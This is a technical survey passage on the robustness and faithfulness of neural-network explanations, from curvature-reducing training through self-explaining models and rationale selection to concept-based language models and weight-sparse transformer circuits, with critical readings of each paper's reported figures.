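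Dombrowski and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of the three methods. They then added random noise to the test images and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. With all three methods, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for the gradient and from 0.53 to 0.82 for IG. Scaling a map doesn't affect its correlation with another, so the improvement doesn't come just from the maps shrinking.

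Moderate settings lowered accuracy little, if at all. Weight decay improved it up to a point. Networks without weight decay stayed below 86.5%, while the best networks reached 88%. Strong weight decay lowered accuracy drastically, and $\beta$ below 5 lowered it slightly. The paper is about deliberate manipulation, but these tests use random noise, which is a much weaker challenge to an explanation. Steadiness alone also doesn't show that an explanation is good. Guided backpropagation already had a correlation of 0.78 without any of the three methods, yet its attributions hardly changed when Adebayo and others randomised the layers nearest the output.

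### Low curvature by design

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) compares several kinds of training on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. The curvature column gives the size of the Hessian relative to the gradient, so shrinking both by the same factor doesn't lower it.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.87 | 158.3 | 54.2 | 96.0% |
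| Low-curvature network | 4.04 | 83.3 | 30.1 | 95.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 1.85 | 57.5 | 33.3 | 96.0% |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 2.02 | 25.5 | 17.1 | 96.2% |
| Adversarial | 1.25 | 27.6 | 24.2 | 96.4% |

The low-curvature network had larger gradients than the natural one but only about half the Hessian norm. Adversarial training and the gradient penalty lowered both. Combining the low-curvature network with a gradient penalty gave the lowest relative curvature, and no method reduced accuracy by more than half a point. These figures measure the networks' geometry, not their explanations, so they show only a tighter bound on how much the gradient can move.

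A *1-Lipschitz* network has a different restriction, which is that its output can't change by more than the distance the input moves. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022) studies explanations of such networks using optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. The restriction limits the length of the gradient to 1 but not how fast the gradient changes. For example, the function $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The restriction is more directly useful for explainers that compare outputs, such as SHAP. Khan and colleagues showed that these explainers are robust when the prediction function is locally smooth.

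### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Adversarial training should steady explanations because it lowers curvature. Bhusal and colleagues compared natural training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added *smoothing block*, and found that adversarial training steadied explanations on the input side but not on the output side.

The block works on feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer passes to the next layer. For a stack of maps $M$, it computes

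$$M + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(M)\big)$$

Here $G_\sigma$ blurs each map separately with a fixed 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, and the 1 × 1 convolution mixes the blurred maps using learned weights. The block then adds the result to the original maps. This is meant to weaken fine-grained fluctuations that would otherwise reach the input gradient, but it may not, because the original maps pass through unblurred and the learned weights can be negative. With a negative weight, the block can subtract a blurred map from its original, which sharpens it.

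The table shows the Gini index (higher is sparser) and relative output stability, or ROS (lower is more stable), averaged over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. The two accuracy columns give the percentage correct on ordinary images and under a PGD attack.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Under attack | Gini, gradient | ROS, gradient | Gini, IG | ROS, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
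| Fashion-MNIST, natural | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.77 | 7.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.83 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, smoothed | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.82 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.61 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.71 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.71 | 4.36 |
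| ImageNette, natural | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.63 | 5.56 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.66 | 5.60 |
| ImageNette, smoothed | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but worsened ROS in every case. The maps of naturally trained networks changed most under random input noise. Adversarial training made them steadier on all three datasets, and smoothing made them steadier still, most clearly on ImageNette.

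Some of the rise in ROS may come from the measure itself, which penalises sparse attributions and steady outputs. The gradient's Gini index and its ROS both rose most on Fashion-MNIST and least on ImageNette, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

With smoothing, ROS is still worse than after natural training in all six comparisons in this table, although Bhusal and colleagues say that smoothing restores stability. For the gradient on CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered ROS from 2.55 to 2.54, a twentieth of the increase from adversarial training. Placing the block after the second or third stage of the network, rather than the first, gave slightly worse results than leaving it out. A second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for IG on CIFAR-10, and 4.16 would be better than natural training.

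Even the larger improvements may be partly due to chance. The formula for the width of the Gaussian filter gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 pixels on Fashion-MNIST. A Gaussian that wide is almost flat over a 3 × 3 patch, so the filter does nearly the same thing as a plain average. Yet when Bhusal and colleagues used a plain average instead, the ROS of IG was 10.18, compared with 8.56 for the Gaussian filter and 9.19 without smoothing. On ImageNette the plain average did better, with 2.52 for the gradient and 5.03 for IG, both better than natural training. Two nearly identical filters shouldn't differ this much, so the results probably vary a lot between training runs. The paper gives no margins of error for these results.

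Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, roughly three times the common 8/255. On ImageNette, it lowered accuracy by 25 points with a budget of only 1/255, and raised the gradient's Gini index by 0.02. Gong and colleagues raised the index by 0.10 on the same dataset with a larger budget and no loss of accuracy, so something probably went wrong in the training run that lost 25 points. One possible cause is that each attack step was twice as large as the whole budget.

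Faithfulness, measured by ROAD-AOPC, changed little on average. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the score for IG from 0.42 to 0.49, and smoothing left it at 0.49. On Fashion-MNIST, smoothing lowered it from 0.31 to 0.28.

The 65 graduate students in the human study all had at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each rated gradient maps from all three networks for 20 images, without knowing which network a map came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether the map gave sufficient information was 2.08 for natural training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's maps the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the naturally trained network's.

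The students clearly preferred the cleaner maps, although 3.33 is not far above neutral. But the study didn't test whether the maps helped anyone predict the network's behaviour or notice its mistakes. The students also gave higher trust ratings to networks that were about ten points less accurate. This is worrying for a bank, since a cleaner map could make applicants trust a worse model.

### Lower curvature from a larger learning rate

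*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) argues that ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can lower curvature without any penalty term if the learning rate is high enough.

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and the loss is $\tfrac12 a w^2$, a valley with curvature $a$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta a$. If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and training can't settle there. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 lowers the limit on curvature from 400 to 4, so training can settle only in much flatter valleys. Researchers call the regime close to this limit the *edge of stability*.

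This limits how sharply the loss bends as the weights change, but explanations depend on changes in the input. The two are connected because weights and inputs multiply each other. In the one-layer network, the derivative of the output is $H'(s)\,x$ with respect to the weights and $H'(s)\,w$ with respect to the input. If training makes the weight derivative small, the input derivative tends to be small too, provided the weights don't grow relative to the input. Near convergence, the size of these derivatives largely determines the curvature of the loss.

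Mehrpanah and colleagues turn this into a proposition that a higher learning rate lowers the expected value of the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The proposition assumes that training is near convergence, that the loss is smooth, and that a ratio of signal size to weights and sensitivity doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the last assumption only on a three-layer network for MNIST. The proof is also weaker than it sounds, because it mainly compares upper limits on curvature, and reducing an upper limit doesn't guarantee lower curvature. They acknowledge that the argument may fail early in training and for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the learning rate of each weight separately.

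To test it, they trained networks on ImageNette and searched for the small perturbation that most changed the gradient's direction. Their sensitivity score is 0 if the direction stays the same and 2 if it reverses. For ResNet50, the large learning rate was 0.5 and the small one 0.005. The Transformer ViT-B/16 became unstable at a single high rate, so its large-rate setting was 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classification layer. Its small rate was 0.001 throughout.

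| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother activation during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation added afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

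The large learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, and training with the penalty took roughly four times as long. Replacing ReLU with softplus after training made ResNet50's explanations perfectly steady but reduced its accuracy to chance. The comparison with adversarial training is less informative, because ResNet50's adversarial perturbations were limited to 0.0001, far less than one grey level.

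The small learning rate is also a weak baseline. A smaller network, Bhusal and colleagues' naturally trained ResNet-18, reached 96.3% on ImageNette, so a network with 77% accuracy was probably far from fully trained. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the rate so that all the alternatives could train, and stopped training at a set loss. The experiment shows that the learning rate matters a lot, but not how much a well-tuned network would gain from raising it.

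On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate lowered ResNet18's gradient sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24. Adversarial training lowered it further, to 0.18, and using softplus during training lowered it to 0.08. The large learning rate also slightly raised the sensitivity of integrated gradients (IG), from 0.11 to 0.14.

### Attention maps

Transformers allow another kind of explanation. They divide an image into patches, and each attention layer gives every patch a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from each of the others. A function called softmax makes these weights positive and sum to 1. People often use the weights as a heat map.

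Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the stability of such a map depends on its *entropy*, which is highest when all the weights are equal. With two patches at maximum entropy, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and can't move. If the layer can produce any weights between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), an attack can move the map by up to 1.13 in ℓ2 distance. With no lower limit on entropy, the maximum is 1.41. Large learning rates tend to lower the minimum entropy, so an attack can move the map further even as the input gradient becomes steadier.

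The proof only limits how far an attention map could move, so the experiments, which measure how far it does move, matter more. The table shows the sensitivity of five attention-based explanations for ViT-B/16 on ImageNette, first at the small learning rate and then at the large one. Rollout and flow trace attention through successive layers. The kernel columns are for a modified network that drops softmax and instead applies a smooth function, GELU, to each of the two sets of numbers that attention multiplies together. Its attention weights don't have to add up to 1.

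| Explanation | Softmax, small → large | Kernel, small → large |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.33 |
| Average of all layers | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 1.01 |

With softmax, the large learning rate made three of the five explanations at least twice as sensitive. But on CIFAR-10, it lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's attention from 0.91 to 0.00. The average entropy there was almost exactly at its maximum under every kind of training, so entropy doesn't seem to explain the difference.

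Kernel attention let the large learning rate help for three of the five explanations. But the kernel network with the large rate was still more sensitive than the softmax network with the small rate on every explanation except flow. Kernel attention also worked only with GELU, and it failed for several explanations on STL10, a dataset with few labelled images. It can't reuse the weights of existing Transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues present it as a way to test their theory, not as a finished solution.

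## Networks that output their own explanations

The methods described so far train a network and then compute an explanation from it. A network can instead compute the explanation first and then derive its output from it, in a step simple enough to check by hand. This partly settles whether the explanation is faithful, because the output follows from it. But deep networks still produce the quantities in the explanation, and those quantities can be as opaque or unstable as before.

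### Linear models with changing coefficients

A linear model explains itself, since its output is a sum with one term per feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the sum but let deep networks supply its terms. A *self-explaining neural network* (SENN) computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly a *concept* is present in the input, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the concept's coefficient. The number of concepts $k$ is small. For tabular data, the concepts can be the input features. For images, the network learns the concepts, and people work out what each one means by looking at the training images in which it is strongest.

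Suppose the bank's network uses two concepts, debt burden and settledness. An applicant has a value of 0.8 for debt burden and 0.5 for settledness, and the coefficients are −1.0 and 0.4 respectively. The output is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so debt burden counted against the applicant four times as much as settledness counted in their favour.

This form alone guarantees nothing. The network could set every concept to 1 for every applicant and do all the work in $\theta$. SENN therefore requires the coefficients to change slowly compared with the concepts, so that near any one applicant the network behaves like a linear model. Training minimises

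$$\mathcal{L}_y + \lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top}J_h(x)\big\rVert + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_h$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the classification loss and $J_h$ contains the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. The term $\mathcal{L}_h$ penalises errors in reconstructing the input from the concepts, and a sparsity penalty makes each input use few of them.

The middle term is the stability penalty. The gradient of $f$ has one part from changes in the concepts and another from changes in the coefficients. Subtracting $\theta^{\top}J_h$ removes the first part and leaves $\sum_i h_i\nabla\theta_i$. In the example, suppose existing debt raises the debt-burden concept one for one and doesn't affect settledness. With fixed coefficients, the output would change by −1.0 per unit of debt. If debt burden's coefficient also falls by 0.5 per unit, the actual rate is −1.0 − 0.8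 × 0.5 = −1.4, and the penalty is 0.4.

The penalty has a loophole because changes in different coefficients can cancel out. If the coefficient on settledness rises by 0.8 per unit of debt at the same time, this adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the rate. The penalty is then zero even though both coefficients are changing.

The loss in accuracy was small. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.1% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one. On COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and scores for their risk of reoffending, SENN reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.6%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider on par with other networks of its size.

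"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" measures stability with a local Lipschitz constant, which for SENN divides the change in the relevance scores $\theta$ by the change in the concepts $h$. SENN was consistently more stable than SHAP, integrated gradients and the other methods tested. If anything, the search for the worst nearby input was more likely to find instability in SENN, because it could follow gradients, while the searches for the other methods had only 40 or 200 trials. However, the measure depends on the size of the scores, which differs between methods.

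A more serious problem is that the measure does not test whether the concepts themselves are stable. If a small perturbation changes $h$ a lot, the denominator grows and the network looks more stable. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concepts and found perturbed digits that a SENN still classified the same way but with very different concept values. They also changed the explanations of a network with constant coefficients, which has a perfect stability score by definition. They suggest adversarial training for the concepts, or a limit on how fast $h$ can change with $x$.

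The sum makes removal tests cleaner because a researcher can remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, without filling any gaps in the image. Removing the concept this way shows exactly how much it contributed, but not what it stands for.

### A sparse linear model for each context

SENN has no mechanism for setting a coefficient to exactly zero. Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, provide one. They divide the inputs into explanatory features $x$, whose effects people want to know, and contextual features $z$, such as time or place. A deep network receives only the context and outputs the coefficients $\beta(z)$ of a linear model, which then makes the prediction $\sum_j x_j\beta_j(z)$. Training minimises the prediction loss subject to

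$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\beta(z_i)\rVert_1 \le C$$

The limit $C$ applies to the average over the $n$ training examples, so the model can use many features in one context and none in another.

The exact zeros come from the network's last layer. The earlier layers produce ordinary coefficients $\eta$, almost none of them zero. The last layer replaces them with the closest coefficients that satisfy the limit, which turn out to be

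$$\beta_{ij} = \mathrm{sgn}(\eta_{ij})\,\max(|\eta_{ij}|-\tau,\,0)$$

Every coefficient moves towards zero by the same amount $\tau$, and any that would cross zero becomes zero. Suppose the context is the type of loan, and the training data consist of one mortgage and one car loan. For debt, income and time in the current job, the earlier layers produce −0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for the mortgage and −0.15, 0.6 and 0.1 for the car loan. With $C = 0.6$, the threshold is $\tau = 0.2$. The mortgage coefficients become −0.7, 0.1 and 0, and the car loan coefficients become 0, 0.4 and 0. Their ℓ1 norms are 0.8 and 0.4, which average $C$. After training, $\tau$ stays fixed, so an applicant's explanation doesn't depend on who else applied that day.

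The coefficients also depend only on the context, not on the explanatory features, so a small change in an applicant's debt can't alter them.

The table gives each method's loss on new data, then the average number of explanatory features it used. A loss of 1 is no better than that of a model that ignores every feature.

| Task | Features available | Contextual lasso | Deep network | Ordinary lasso |
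|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 5 | 0.498 / 2.9 | 0.515 / 5 | 0.892 / 5.0 |
| Home energy use | 25 | 0.356 / 2.8 | 0.433 / 25 | 0.690 / 11.6 |
| Progression of Parkinson's disease | 16 | 0.113 / 1.6 | 0.367 / 16 | 0.885 / 3.1 |
| Popularity of news articles | 51 | 0.906 / 12.6 | 0.903 / 51 | 0.914 / 22.4 |

The contextual lasso was the sparsest method on all four tasks and beat the deep network on three, but part of its sparsity comes from having the context network do more of the prediction. In the energy-use task, the contextual features are the hour, day and month. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the median share of nonzero coefficients was 0%. Thompson and colleagues explain that the house's sensors are irrelevant when little is happening there. The prediction then depends only on the intercept, a constant term that the network calculates from the time. An explanation with no features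 is as sparse as possible, but it doesn't show how the network calculated the intercept.

The Parkinson's result probably has a similar cause. The data are 5,875 voice recordings from 42 patients, and the context is the patient's age and sex, which together nearly identify the patient. Because the recordings were split at random, the same patients probably appear in the training and test data. The network could learn each patient's usual severity and put it in the intercept, leaving little for the voice measurements to explain. The other methods had the same information, so the comparison is fair, but predicting severity for a new patient would be harder.

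Run stability depends on the amount of data. On synthetic data with 50 explanatory and five contextual features, networks trained from different random weights selected almost the same features once they had 10,000 examples, but their selections overlapped less with smaller samples. The method may also select one feature arbitrarily from a group of highly correlated ones. Unlike LassoNet, it can't guarantee that a feature has a zero coefficient in every context, so a bank could not use it to rule out any influence from an applicant's address.

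### Predicting from a few selected words

A long text has too many words for a coefficient on each to be readable. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, use two networks instead. A *selector* processes the whole text and marks each word with 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). A *predictor* receives only the words marked 1, known as the *rationale*, and predicts the label $y$ from them. Nobody has to mark the right words for training. If $m_t$ is the mark on word $t$ and $\hat y$ is the prediction, training minimises the average of

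$$(\hat y-y)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_t m_t + \lambda_2\sum_t|m_t-m_{t-1}|$$

The second term penalises long rationales. The third penalises scattered ones by counting how often the marks switch between 0 and 1. The marks (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) both keep three words, but the first switches twice and the second five times. The first therefore receives a smaller penalty, and it keeps a phrase rather than three separate words.

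Marks of 0 or 1 can't change gradually, so ordinary backpropagation can't train the selector. Lei and colleagues' selector instead outputs probabilities. They draw a few random selections for each text and adjust the weights to make selections with low loss more likely. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks (2024)* explains that later models either keep this random approach or replace the marks with continuous values during training.

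Later work also gives more control over length. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) penalises a rationale only for the part that exceeds a target length. If the target is 20% of a 100-word text, a 15-word rationale has no penalty and a 30-word rationale has a penalty of $0.1\lambda_1$. SPECTRA, a model that *CREST* (2023) builds on, has a hard limit, so with the same setting it would never select more than 20 words.

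Lei and colleagues tested their model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. People had labelled the sentences of about 1,000 reviews by topic. Of the words the model selected to explain its appearance ratings, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that used attention weights. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. The rationales contained only 7% to 14% of the words in the reviews. These percentages only measure whether the selected words came from the right sentences, so any word in those sentences counted as correct, even a comma.

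### When the rationale is a code

A rationale can be short and sufficient for the prediction without containing the reason for it. The selector has access to the whole review, so it can predict the rating itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it might select a comma from every negative review and the word "the" from every positive one. The predictor learns that a comma means negative, and its predictions are accurate. The rationale shows the comma that the predictor relies on, but leaves out what made the review negative.

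Nothing in the loss discourages this. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes the standard method as training the two networks together and measuring how informative a rationale is by how well the predictor does with it. The length penalty is even lower for the code than for a genuine rationale. In the middle of a text, a genuine rationale such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" adds $6\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$ to the loss, while a single comma adds $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$.

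Researchers call this failure *degeneration* and have proposed several remedies. Yu and others (2019) train another predictor on the words that the selector left out and penalise the selector when that predictor does well. If the selector picked only a comma, all the evidence would be in the remaining words, and the penalty would be high. *FR* (2022) has the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors, and needs only the basic penalties on length and scatter. Sharing should make it harder for the two networks to interpret the same word differently. Training them separately would remove the incentive for a code, since the selector would not be rewarded for signals that only the predictor can decode. But as long as the selector processes the full text, its choices can carry information that the selected words do not.

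### Concepts inside a language model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a sum over concepts to a much larger network, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. This language model has 8 billion weights and generates text by filling in masked tokens (words or parts of words), several at a time.

In an ordinary language model, the last hidden layer produces a vector $v$, and a linear layer turns it into a logit for every possible token. Steerling-8B first rewrites this vector as

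$$v = \sum_i k_iK_i + \sum_j u_jU_j + r$$

Each $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of a named concept such as a topic or a tone, and $K_i$ is a vector the model learns for that concept. The second sum does the same for a larger number of unnamed concepts, and $r$ is the remainder. Because the final layer is linear, every logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. The concept vectors are the same for every input, as in the network with constant coefficients that Zheng and colleagues attacked, so the stability of an explanation depends on the concept strengths.

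The named concepts come from a language model's tags for 44 million passages. Clustering reduced roughly 500 million tags to over 33,000 concepts, and a smaller model then labelled the training text with them. In a small study, people rated how well concept names fitted the words typical of each concept. The automated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

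Besides predicting text, training has three other objectives:

- The strengths of the named concepts should match the labels of the passage.
- The unnamed concepts should reproduce the part of $v$ that the named ones miss.
- The named and unnamed parts should be uncorrelated.

Early in training, the model uses the correct labels in place of its own concept strengths. This is meant to limit *leakage*, in which a concept named "sports" also encodes something else, such as gender.

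### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. *Agreement* means that an attribution predicts, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when someone removes a token or alters a concept. *Validity* means that training prepared the model for such changes. Removal tests that cover pixels with grey patches often fail the validity condition.

At the last layer, a concept's contribution to a logit matches the effect of deleting the concept there, because the logit is a sum of such contributions. If a concept contributes 1.2 to the logit for "judge", deleting it lowers the logit by exactly 1.2. But to steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues also add the concept's vector in earlier layers. Later layers transform the vector, so the sum no longer gives the exact effect.

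For tokens, the validity of the explanations rests on training the model on text in which masks stand for missing tokens. Madsen and colleagues score the tokens using integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Training covered only the two ends of the path from the mask to the token, not the whole path as they claim, because the points between are blends of mask and token that never occur in the training text.

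Neither condition guarantees that a concept's name is right or that the concepts account for much of the output. Madsen and colleagues therefore set further requirements for a model they call inherently interpretable, including accurate concept names and a minimum share of the prediction that the attribution must cover.

### Accuracy at scale

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. According to Madsen and colleagues, its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is a good result for a model with built-in explanations, but differences in computation and training data make it impossible to tell how much the concepts reduce performance.

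Smaller models provide a better comparison, because Madsen and colleagues trained them with and without concepts on the same data. The researchers conclude that concepts worsen performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale, but their fitted curves are too uncertain to establish this. For models of Steerling's type, the estimated lowest achievable loss is 2.66 without concepts and 1.94 with them, which would mean that concepts eventually improve the model. But the 90% interval for the second figure runs from 0.14 to 2.47. The smallest models also distort the trend, since the concept layer makes up 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

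Madsen and colleagues also report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to Steerling-8B's logits. This includes the unnamed concepts, which are trained to reproduce whatever the named ones miss. If the named concepts contributed 2.0 to a logit, the unnamed ones 2.4 and the remainder 0.6, the figure would be 88%, although named concepts would account for only 40%. A language model rated how well each named concept's name matches the tokens it promotes, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. These ratings improved with scale in the smaller models.

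All of these results come from Guide Labs' evaluation of its own model. Madsen and colleagues also argue that a shared list of concepts makes explanations comparable between training runs. The list keeps the names of the named concepts the same, but two runs could still attribute the same prediction to different concepts, and the unnamed concepts can't be matched by name.

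## Sparse weights and small circuits

An attribution can show the bank which features or concepts counted against an applicant, but not how the network computed a refusal from them. Steerling-8B calculates every logit as a sum of concept contributions, but it still uses billions of ordinary weights to calculate the concept strengths. To explain that calculation, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is enough to produce a given behaviour.

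This is hard in an ordinary network because almost every neuron is connected to all the inputs available to it. A Transformer keeps a vector for each token, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from its entries (*channels*) and adds to them. With 2,048 channels, a neuron has 2,048 incoming weights, almost none of them zero, and a complete account of what activates it must include them all. Single neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, *superposition*, is that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one, so its concepts must share neurons.

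Sparse autoencoders try to separate a network's concepts after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) instead trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero. If 99% of the weights are zero, a neuron that could read from 2,048 channels reads from about 20 on average, and the network has too few connections to spread a concept over many neurons.

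Dense networks may be less tangled than the superposition hypothesis implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce.

### How training imposes the zeros

Gao and colleagues trained small Transformers, most with eight layers, to predict the next token in Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if two weights are kept in a matrix with weights 0.9, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the last two become 0. If the next update moves the third weight to 0.04 and leaves the second at 0.03, the third is kept and the second becomes 0. New connections can therefore form during training, but the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, which an ℓ1 penalty can't guarantee.

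Training starts with a dense network and gradually removes weights, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left. A milder limit allows only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. One table stays dense. It adjusts each prediction using only the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow each other.

### Isolating a circuit

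The test suite has 20 handmade tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the network has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested.

For each task, pruning searches for the smallest set of *nodes* that can still perform it. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes, so a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel counts as three nodes and two edges.

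Every node gets a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text, a method called *mean ablation*. The weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. Because an on/off switch has no useful gradient, backpropagation treats it as a smooth curve. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The main measure of interpretability is the number of edges in the resulting circuit, averaged over the tasks.

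The circuit is sufficient by construction, since it reaches the target loss with everything else frozen. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues freeze only the circuit and leave the rest of the network running, and performance on the task collapses.

### Quotation marks and brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both single and double quotes. The other is a quote classifier, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

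A later attention head performs the second step. An attention head matches a *query* from the current token against a *key* from each earlier token, and the match determines how much of that token's *value* it copies. In this head, the query is nearly constant, the key comes from the quote detector and the value comes from the quote classifier. If the classifier is 1 at an opening double quote, and the head puts 95% of its attention there and the rest on tokens with a value of 0, it copies 0.95 to the end of the string. This raises the logit for a closing double quote. For an opening single quote, the head copies −0.95, which favours a closing single quote.

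The detector, the classifier and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

The bracket circuit is messier but provides better evidence, because it led to a prediction about the whole network. One attention head averages the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. With 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1. But with 40 tokens, two brackets give 0.05, so the network should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar capability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also made the sparse network close a flat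 list twice.

Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose ones that looked simple.

### Circuit size and capability

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Some of this difference may come from how edges are counted. Pruning removes whole nodes rather than individual edges, so if a dense circuit keeps 10 channels and 10 neurons, all 100 weights between them count as edges, including those that hardly matter.

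*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) illustrates the problem in vision Transformers that were pruned after training. Circuits in the dense network used 22.8% of its weights. Circuits in the pruned networks used 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points more of the remaining weights, so by this measure pruning made them slightly more complex. But when a network has lost 70% of its weights, even 25% of the remainder is less than 8% of the original number. A plain edge count would therefore make the pruned network look about three times simpler.

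Counting nodes avoids this problem, and by that measure sparse training keeps part of its advantage. In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

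In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both, because each neuron then has fewer connections and the network has more ways to arrange them. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny for a language model.

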